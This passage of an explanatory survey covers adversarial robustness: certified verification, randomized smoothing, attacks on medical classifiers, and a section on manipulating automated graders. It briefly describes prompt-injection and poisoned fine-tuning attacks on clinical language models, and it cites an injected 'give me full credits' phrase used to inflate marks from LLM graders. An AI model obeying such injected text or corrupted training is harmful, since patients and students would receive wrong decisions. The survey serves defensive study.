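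*Branch and bound* removes the error by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1\le x_2$, the first unit outputs zero and the score is at most 0.2. If $x_1>x_2$, then $h_2$ is below 0.1, but the bound on the score is still 0.4, so the search splits this case again by whether the second unit is on. With the second unit off, the score is $h_1$, which is at most 0.3. With both units on, $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel and the score is exactly 0.1. The score is below 0.35 in every case, which completes the certificate.

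Once the search has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear, and the examiner can calculate the worst case exactly. Given enough time, the search therefore always ends in a proof or an adversarial example, and researchers call such a method *complete*. With a cutoff of 0.25, it would have found $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, which score 0.3. IBP alone is *incomplete*, meaning that it can prove robustness but may fail to do so even when no adversarial example exists.

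Since every undecided unit can double the number of cases, practical tools try to avoid splitting. One way is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. In the example, $h_1\le 0.75(x_1-x_2+0.1)$ and $h_2\le 0.5(x_2-x_1+0.3)$ across the permitted set. Adding these gives

$$s\le 0.25(x_1-x_2)+0.225\le 0.3,$$

which proves the result without any splitting, because the lines keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds are rarely exact in larger networks, but they let the search discard many cases early. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

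### Why exact answers are hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within given limits is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard but an adversarial example is quick to check once found.

One benchmark in the competition shows why verification is hard by encoding logic puzzles as ReLU networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test this condition, because $\max(0,\,b-a-c)$ equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such unit per condition, plus a few that reject values between 0 and 1, can produce the forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

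NP-completeness describes the worst cases, however. Four of the competing tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track contained 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a required property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

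| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
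| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A model's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The tool answered every question about VGG16, but in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. It failed to answer 77 of 200 questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a simple method could prove robustness. The tool's overall success rate of 94% therefore depends on which questions the organisers included, and doesn't predict how often a bank's verifier would succeed.

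The collision-avoidance networks are probably a better guide to verifying lending models because they are small, with five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first attempted the 186 verification problems for these networks, some took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Errors in the proofs

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 1,135 in total. An unfinished prototype gave 955 of them, but the winner also made one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no known error, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

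False proofs can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so other tools were unlikely to expose any false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. One benchmark tests for false proofs by planting counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks miss, and the tool that came fourth overall got eight of those questions wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

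A subtler problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, and different software can round them differently. If the score is almost exactly at the cutoff, rounding may change the decision that the certificate guarantees. Requiring the proof to hold with a small margin would prevent most such cases.

### Training networks that are easier to prove robust

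A network can withstand known attacks and still be almost impossible to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on adversarial examples, and it kept 72.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true verification rate of up to about 26%, but α,β-CROWN also verified none of the ten for their four other adversarially trained networks.

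*Certified training* makes proofs easier by including them in the training. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input that an attack has found, which may be less than the true worst case. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst case, usually the one from IBP. The best methods combine the two. In a simple version, the training loss is

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}},$$

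where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the bound gets. Melis and colleagues replaced the first part with a term that trains the new network, even on attacked images, to match the outputs that the adversarially trained network gives on the originals. When they lowered $\alpha$, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose. *Certified accuracy*, the share of cases that the network gets right with a certificate, also rose at first and then collapsed.

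Bounds tighter than IBP's work worse in training, even though they work better for verification. One explanation is that they make the training loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results as percentages. SortNet is a network designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs. The last row shows the most robust model for this limit in Bunzel's comparison of RobustBench models.

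| Model | Limit | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | none of 10 images |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| VNN-COMP benchmark network | 2/255 | 83.54 | not given | 66.04 |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | none of 10 images |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
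| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84 | not given | 40.39 |
| Most robust on RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | not given |

For Melis and colleagues' network at 8/255, the proof and the attack put robust accuracy between 35.84% and 36.69%, leaving almost no uncertainty. The RobustBench model's robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, with no published lower bound. A new attack would have to fool the model on about another 35% of the test images to bring it below SortNet's guaranteed 40.39%. That seems unlikely, since figures for adversarially trained models have mostly held up under newer attacks, but nobody can rule it out.

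The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is smaller on easier tasks. On handwritten digits, with changes limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% accuracy, slightly more than the 93.83% their adversarially trained network kept under attack.

Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier runs. For the VNN-COMP network with 66.04% certified accuracy, another 6.58% of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. Across six networks and 60,000 images, 2,994 cases timed out, using about 35 days of computing time in total.

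SortNet avoids this computation. It is a *Lipschitz network*, designed so that its scores cannot change faster than a fixed limit. CLEVER could only estimate such a limit, but SortNet's is guaranteed, so dividing the model's lead by it gives a certificate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz networks the unquestioned state of the art for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, the design restricts what the network can learn, and scaling up has not fully solved this problem. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters, but as its developers scaled up with extra generated images, ordinary accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell.

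### Proofs for tree ensembles

Many lenders use tree ensembles. Proofs for these models also start with a quick bound, then use a search to make it exact. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that a single tree can be verified in time proportional to its size. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by a range for each field. The examiner finds the leaves whose boxes overlap the permitted set and checks their outputs. For ensembles, the problem is NP-complete.

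Suppose an applicant earning 39,000 can claim any income from 36,000 to 42,000, and the lender approves total scores above zero. The first tree adds 0.4 for incomes above 40,000 and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The second adds 0.3 for incomes below 38,000 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. Adding the highest score from each tree gives 0.7, but the applicant can't reach this total because no income is both above 40,000 and below 38,000. The actual total is −0.1 for incomes below 38,000, −0.9 from 38,000 to 40,000, and −0.1 above 40,000, so the lender rejects the applicant whatever income they claim.

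Chen and colleagues turn this check into a graph problem by linking two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A set with one leaf from each tree, all linked to each other, then corresponds to an outcome the attacker can reach. Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region.

Finding the worst such set gives the exact answer. For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues find the exact worst case for each small group of trees and add up the results. The total is a valid bound that tightens as the groups get larger, so the examiner can stop at any time. On models trained on ten datasets, the method was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method, and it gave tight bounds for ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

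*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) writes the model and the robustness claim as one logical formula and gives it to a general-purpose solver, which returns a proof or a counterexample. The method worked on models with hundreds of trees. An examiner could add to the formula the rules that real records obey, so that the solver considers only feasible attacks. The tests showed that a model's confidence in a decision was a poor guide to that decision's robustness, and that shallow trees tended to be more robust than deep ones of similar accuracy.

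*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a tool that gives an exact answer when it can and a bound otherwise. Veritas found exact answers more often than earlier tools and was orders of magnitude faster.

Another option is to train trees that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) requires a "large spread" between the values at which different trees split the same field, so that a permitted change can cross a split in only one of them. The splits at 38,000 and 40,000 would break this rule. When an ensemble satisfies the rule, a single permitted change can reach the worst leaf in every tree, so the quick bound is exact.

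Exact methods could also resolve conflicting results from different attacks. For example, two query attacks gave opposite results about the robustness of FraudBench's XGBoost model for card fraud. A verifier could show which transactions a fraudster can disguise, given a single stated limit on how much each transaction can change.

### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods above, which need the model's parameters, *randomized smoothing* needs only queries to the model, because it certifies a new system built around the model. The system makes many copies of an input $x$, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every field of each copy, and returns the output that the model gives most often.

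Let $p$ be a lower confidence bound on the winning output's share of the votes. If $p$ is more than one half, no change to $x$ with an $L_2$ distance below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies.

The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, which moves when $x$ is altered. In the worst case, the model gives the winning output only on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards the other side. After a move of distance $r$, the share of copies that get the winning output is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. This falls to one half when $r=R$. No other shape of boundary makes the share fall faster, so the proof doesn't depend on the model's internals.

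Suppose the model gives the same output on all 100,000 noisy copies. The examiner cannot conclude that $p$ is 1, because rare exceptions may have escaped the sample. At 99.9% confidence, $p$ is the value for which 100,000 agreements in a row would have a probability of 0.001:

$$p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993.$$

This gives $\Phi^{-1}(p)\approx 3.8$, so $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$. With a lower bound of 90%, $R$ would be only 0.32. $R$ grows slowly with the number of copies. A million unanimous copies would raise it from 0.95 to about 1.09, but would take ten times as much computation.

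The radius also covers a smaller change to each value when an attacker can change more values at once. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so an $L_2$ distance of 0.95 covers a change of only $0.95/\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 0.017$, or about 4.4/255, to all of them at once. To certify RobustBench's limit of 8/255 this way with 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ has to be at least 0.46, and the model then has to recognise much noisier images. The problem is smaller for a loan record with 28 numeric fields. Covering a change of 0.1 to every field takes a radius of 0.53, which is possible with $\sigma=0.25$ if the winning share is at least 98.3%.

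The certificate covers only the smoothed system, so smoothing doesn't get around the limits on certifying an unmodified model with queries. If a bank certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original model to save time, it has no guarantee. The deployed system has to add noise and take a vote on every application, and it needs a rule for close votes, such as referring the case to a person. Because the guarantee is statistical, up to one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average at 99.9% confidence.

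At 1,000 queries per second, a vote over 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds. Researchers are working on versions that need less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests with 10,000 samples on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. More accurate methods are often slower. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the methods that certify the greatest number of large photographs use diffusion models, a type of image generator that can remove the noise before classification, but they are 9 to 12 times slower than the alternative the paper proposes.

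### What a certificate covers

A verifier needs a mathematical definition of the permitted set. This is easy to write for a few numeric fields with upper and lower limits. Categorical fields take more work because a box of numeric ranges also contains impossible mixtures of categories, so the examiner has to verify each combination separately. If the attacker can change three such fields, with 5, 4 and 10 values, there are 200 combinations to check per record. Gaussian noise also turns categories into impossible mixtures, so smoothing for categorical fields needs a different kind of noise, such as random swaps, and a different formula.

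Text has no natural box, so for one VNN-COMP benchmark, researchers wrote variants of a sentence, converted each variant to 30 numbers with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that a small network classified every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be a set of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so neither result shows for certain how the network would classify real sentences.

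A certificate also covers only one input. If a verifier certifies 410 of 1,000 test applications, a lender can estimate that about 41% of similar future applications would pass, plus or minus three percentage points, but the lender doesn't know which ones.

The lender could instead run the verifier on each application as it arrives. The record may already contain lies, but a certificate can still help if the limits on changes are symmetric. If every field in the true record is within 0.1 of its submitted value, a certificate that covers changes of up to 0.1 around the submitted record also covers the true one, so the lies did not affect the decision. If the limits differ by direction, the verifier has to check every record that could have been altered to produce the submitted one.

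A proof can cover every possible case when a network has very few inputs. Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether safety conditions for control systems hold for all states within fixed limits. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving that the conditions hold in six and fail in the other six.

### Whether only proofs should count

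Some researchers think testing a model with attacks is too weak to support claims about robustness. Chistyakova and Pautov question relying on such tests in safety-critical settings, because nobody can guarantee that current defences will withstand future attacks. Tramèr and colleagues provided evidence for this view when they broke thirteen defences, most of which had already withstood attacks designed specifically for them. A correct certificate, however, holds against every attack within its limits, including those not yet invented.

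The main objection to certificates is that they often cover smaller changes than those a model will face. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools try to certify robots' image classifiers against camera movements. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a moving robot's camera would shake. In lending, a certificate for changes of up to 5,000 in stated income gives no protection against an applicant who forges payslips for an extra 20,000.

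This objection applies equally to attacks that use the same limits. Running AutoAttack at 8/255, for example, doesn't test larger changes either. Attacks have an advantage when nobody can write down the set of permitted changes. A tester can pay people to rewrite essays or prepare false applications and see which ones fool the model, but there is no way to certify a model against "anything a person might try".

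The other difficulty is that these proofs have practical drawbacks. Chistyakova and Pautov themselves list slower decisions, changes to training, fewer usable designs and lower accuracy, and they expect these drawbacks to lead developers to look for alternatives.

Requiring proof seems reasonable when a tree ensemble evaluates a short loan form, because the lender can state the limits and existing tools can often check them. For images, requiring proof would currently mean choosing SortNet, which misclassifies 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, over a model that misclassifies about 6%.

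## Evidence on medical models

The usual argument that people would attack a medical model starts from the money they could gain. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, makes this argument about insurance claims. American doctors and hospitals send insurers a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and insurers use software, increasingly with learned models, to pick out claims they should not pay. Some providers already adjust their claims to get past this software. They may upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, or they may choose among true codes. For example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination, and suggested billing instead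 for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, so a threat model limited to false statements would not cover this tactic.

The article and an earlier preprint, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), add some hypothetical cases:

- An insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model calls it malignant, so a dermatologist who earns money from each operation alters the photographs.
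- A drug company alters the scans that patients have after treatment, so that a model measures smaller tumours.
- A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid adds codes or phrases that lower the patient's risk score.
- An insurer has to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms the diagnosis, so it alters images of mild cases to make the model miss them.

The dermatologist wants false positives and the insurer in the last case wants false negatives, so a test should report the two types of error separately. Most of the experiments below instead count all wrong outputs together.

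Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, also considered attacks meant to hurt patients and thought them unlikely, because pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

### Three image classifiers from 2018

To support their argument in the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks, one each for detecting diabetic eye damage in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet.

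One attack used PGD to make changes too small to see. The other pasted in a visible patch designed to work on any image and in any position. As a control, the researchers pasted in ordinary patches made from the real images that the model most confidently assigned to the wrong class. For the transfer attacks, they designed the changes on a separately trained copy of the network. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

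| Input | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, full access | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The ordinary patches did much less damage, so the adversarial ones did not work just by covering part of the image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could stick an adversarial patch on the camera lens without touching the files. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes, in its background on attacks, that attackers can also make invisible changes that work on any input. For heart recordings, an attacker could compute one pattern in advance and add it to every patient's trace.

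The transfer results probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the substitute had the same design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker could guess the design, since most medical image models start from one of a few public networks. That seems fair, but the hospital's training images would be harder to guess. The three networks also had no defences, and transfer attacks hardly worked on the adversarially trained networks that Djilani and colleagues tested.

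### Whether medical images are easier to attack

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the three tasks with the same type of network and looked for the smallest change that would fool it. With full access to the network and changes limited to 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the retinal and chest images and 0.4% on the skin images. The paper concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which often need changes above 8/255.

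These results aren't directly comparable. The 8/255 figure is for attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label on natural images, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels. With two classes, an attack only has to push the image across one boundary. The chest model was also weak even without an attack. It was right on 94% of unaltered images, but its area under the ROC curve was only 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Most of its accuracy probably came from correctly labeling healthy chests.

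Ma and colleagues give two explanations for the vulnerability. Medical images can have complex textures that draw the network's attention away from the diseased area. The explanation they consider more important is that a network built to recognize 1,000 kinds of object is too complex for a simple medical task, and its loss rises steeply around each image. They base this second explanation on plots of the loss around example images, but training smaller networks on the same tasks would have tested it more directly.

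The attacks were also easy to detect. A simple detector that used the network's internal values ranked altered images above unaltered ones at least 98.65% of the time, on all three tasks and against all four attacks. On natural images, comparable detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. The altered medical images stood out because the attacks changed the network's response to regions far from the disease.

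However, the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Tramèr and colleagues easily got past a similar detector once they designed their attack around it. Ma and colleagues themselves expect that attacks aimed at the diseased area could produce more normal-looking internal values. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) reports in its review of the field that Yao and colleagues have since developed a method that does this.

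False alarms would be a problem even without such attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, and one image in 10,000 is altered. In a million images, it would catch 99 of the 100 altered ones and flag about 10,000 genuine ones. A hospital would have to investigate roughly a hundred alarms to find one attack.

### Tissue slides and transformers

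Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared network designs on microscope slides of tumours, mainly to sort kidney cancers into three types. They trained the networks on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. The table gives the area under the ROC curve when PGD attacks had full access to the model, at perturbation limits of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015.

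| Network | Unaltered | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

On a harder task, sorting stomach cancers into two types, the ordinary ResNet fell from 0.782 to 0.000 under the strong attack. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' table, the ResNet with adversarial training did better than the ordinary transformer at every attack strength. They still conclude that transformers are inherently robust and that hospitals should use them for this kind of work. They prefer the transformer because adversarial training requires knowing which attack to expect. Their results partly support this, since training on PGD did not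 protect the ResNet against AdvDrop, though it did protect it against four other attacks.

The attacks were also extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the strong attack changes each value by at most 0.4 of one grey level in an 8-bit image, and saving the image as 8-bit would round the change away. A real attacker would have to make larger changes, but could do so without anyone noticing. In a blinded test, people began to notice the alterations only at about 0.13 in attacks on the transformer and 0.19 in attacks on the ResNet. At a limit of 0.1, PGD fooled the ordinary transformer on 61% of image tiles and the ordinary ResNet on 64%, so the transformer's advantage almost disappeared.

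Even these figures may be too low. Ma and colleagues' ResNets misclassified nearly every image at a limit of 1/255, about 25 times smaller. A success rate stuck near 60% at such a large limit suggests the attack was not working properly, for example because its step sizes were badly chosen.

Many newer pathology systems build on *foundation models*, large networks trained on millions of slides and then used for many tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that these models typically use vision transformers, and that attackers can exploit how transformers relate each part of an image to every other part. A model therefore still needs to be tested for robustness even if it uses a transformer.

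### Health questionnaires

Liu attacked a system that predicts whether a patient will die within four years. The system asks up to eight questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The data came from an American health survey with 182,630 records, and the model used 50 fields, such as age, body mass index and difficulty climbing stairs. Liu wrote 247 rules, such as that a man cannot be pregnant, to keep the altered answers medically plausible.

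Six attacks with full access to the model changed its prediction for between 33% and 65% of 1,000 people it had classified correctly. These are averages over seven limits on how much each field could change, and the loosest lets every field take any value in its range. The smallest limit, which is more informative, allows changes of about three years in age, 1.5 points in body mass index, and similar amounts in every other field. At this limit, one-step gradient attacks succeeded in 18% of cases and AutoAttack in 37%.

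The rules offer less assurance than the headline figure suggests. Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible records, but this is the share of combinations of attack and limit that passed a first check on value ranges (41 of 42), not a share of records. Liu's examples of corrected violations also include a glucose reading, although glucose is not among the model's 50 fields, so it is unclear how the rules worked in practice.

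Some of the changes could also alter the correct prediction. Liu justifies them partly as ageing or weight gain, but someone who is ten years older is more likely to die. In addition, at least 90% of the 1,000 were probably survivors whom the attack made look likely to die, since only 4.5% of people in the data died. Someone seeking extra care might want that prediction, but an applicant for life insurance would want to look likely to survive.

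### Language models in clinics

An attacker has many more ways to manipulate a model that reads clinical notes. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on real patient data in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. One puts malicious instructions into the model's input, and the other adds corrupted examples to the data used to adapt the model to medicine. Both open and proprietary models were vulnerable across tasks in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. The corrupted training data barely reduced the models' scores on medical benchmarks, so a hospital that checked only those scores could easily miss the corruption.

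Finlayson and colleagues describe a subtler manipulation, in which a doctor replaces "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" to lower a hypothetical opioid risk score. A colleague reading the note would find nothing wrong, whereas an instruction telling the model what to conclude would look odd to anyone who saw it. A filter for suspicious instructions would not catch the synonyms. It might not stop the instructions either, since most of the twelve defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested failed against attacks adapted to them.

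### AI agents as security auditors

Hospitals rarely employ people who can run such tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, a study from July, asked whether AI agents could do it for them. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write and run the code for an audit without human help. The score for the audited model is

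$$100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{gradient}}+0.25\,s_{\text{privacy}}+0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}}+0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}}).$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first measures how well the model withstands a one-step gradient attack. The second measures how hard it is to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data, and the third measures how closely the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. For the last part, the agent moves a record in small steps towards a record from the opposite class and counts the steps until the output changes.

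The agents audited six models, three for breast cancer diagnosis and three for deaths in intensive care. They got full marks if the overall score was within 5 points of a reference answer and each part was within 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks in all 18 runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o got full marks in 11. In its other seven runs, it ended the session without writing a report five times, left the file empty once, and once combined correct parts into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. That version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current agents.

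The instructions included pseudocode for every attack, so the study shows that agents can follow an audit plan, but not that they can devise one or recognize a poor one. This plan has serious weaknesses. Its gradient attack uses gradients from a logistic regression trained as a substitute, rather than from the audited model itself. Both adversarially trained XGBoost models scored a perfect 1.0 on this attack, and Eniolade acknowledges that either they were robust or the substitute gave the attack unhelpful directions.

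The boundary test is also misleading. The logistic regression for breast cancer scored 0.004 on the gradient attack, close to total failure, but 0.974 on the boundary test. The gradient attack moved each of the 30 fields by 0.15, a straight-line distance of about 0.82. The boundary test moved records up to 5 units yet rarely changed the output, presumably because it moved them in the wrong direction.

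Under the scoring system's weights, a model that failed the gradient attack completely but did perfectly on everything else would still score 65, enough for a "conditional" verdict instead of "not recommended". Eniolade took the scoring system from his own earlier preprint, which nobody has independently reviewed.

### Whether attacks on medical models are realistic

Some readers of the 2018 preprint objected that nobody would use adversarial examples in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sophisticated attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". In his FAQ, Finlayson conceded that attacks on imaging systems were not yet realistic, because he could find no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals. He was more worried about other failures, such as models that stop working when the patient population changes.

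Liu and Eniolade, writing in 2025 and 2026, still rely on the 2019 article as evidence of the danger and describe no real attack on a diagnostic model in use. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because people can't see a well-made alteration and, according to Eniolade, hospitals deploy these models without formal adversarial testing.

A dishonest doctor could cheat more simply by submitting another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. An altered image of the right patient would pass this check. If the doctor altered only borderline cases, a second expert might not be able to say the model was wrong.

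Doctors who would never submit a fake image might still rotate a real one, or take several photographs and submit the one that gets the result they want. Taking more photographs requires no technical skill, and each one gives the model another chance to make a mistake, much as resubmitting an image did with the randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

The objection therefore seems strongest against invisible noise on diagnostic images, which most of the experiments measured. It is much weaker for insurance claims, where providers have a motive to adjust their inputs and already do so habitually, but none of these experiments tested a claims model.

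Finlayson, Ma, Ghaffari Laleh, Liu and Eniolade all attacked models built for research, not diagnostic products that a regulator had cleared for sale. Most of their attacks needed either full access to the model or a close copy of it. A commercial product might compress images or reject poor ones before they reach the model, which could weaken an attack, but it might also be just as fragile as the research models.

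The experiments also leave out the clinician who would normally see the result. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured when people notice that an image has changed, but a doctor can miss the change and still see that the diagnosis is wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* involved human readers, but it tested only one diagnostic model and left the effect of altered images on radiologists' own diagnoses to future work. Without a study of that effect, nobody knows how many of the model's errors would reach a patient.

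Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy, which in medicine means wrong diagnoses for patients whose images nobody has altered. Suppose adversarial training stops every attack but adds 20 errors per 1,000 patients. If all errors are equally serious, the training reduces total harm only if attacks would otherwise cause more than 20 errors per 1,000 patients. For a diagnostic model that is rarely attacked, protecting the images from tampering may be better.

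Finlayson and colleagues propose that cameras and scanners store a *hash* of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator could later compare the stored hash with the hash of the image the model received. This would expose any pixel changes made after the picture was taken, without reducing the model's accuracy. It would not expose a patch on the lens, an unusual camera angle or a choice among several genuine photographs.

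## Evidence on automated grading and student prediction

Altering a medical image takes software and access to the file, but a student who wants a higher mark from an automated grader only has to write something extra in the answer. The student also benefits directly from the higher mark.

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic attacker, a student who submits each answer once and gets back only a score. The student doesn't know which model does the grading, its instructions or the rubric, and in an exam doesn't know the questions in advance. They therefore need a single piece of text they can add to any answer. Many query attacks on loan and image models assume far more access, often thousands of queries about one record.

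A student who can submit only once can still practise at home on any commercial model, and if a text that raises the mark there also works on the school's grader, the whole class can use it. Failure is also easier to define in grading than in lending. Text that answers no part of the question deserves no marks, so any rise it causes is an error.

### Older scorers and older tricks

Before large language models, automated scorers learned to predict marks from human-graded answers, and simple tricks fooled many of them. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Filighera and colleagues reported in 2020 that disorganised answers full of relevant keywords often got higher marks. The same year, Ding and colleagues showed that random characters and shuffled words made automated graders much less accurate. In 2024, Filighera's group got language models such as BERT and T5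 to accept wrong answers by inserting adjectives and adverbs, which human graders seldom noticed.

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that essay scorers missed tricks that students commonly use to bluff in exams. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) offers an explanation. The neural scorers it examined treated an essay as a "bag of words", so they responded to which words appeared rather than how the argument fitted together.

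Some newer graders handle padding better. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to look for skills such as collaboration in short answers, then calculates a mark with a simple regression. Duplicating the answer lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. In an earlier study of a different scorer, duplication had raised marks by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. Adding a restatement of the scenario made answers 77% longer but hardly changed the average, while adding a memorised stock sentence about being respectful raised it to 3.28.

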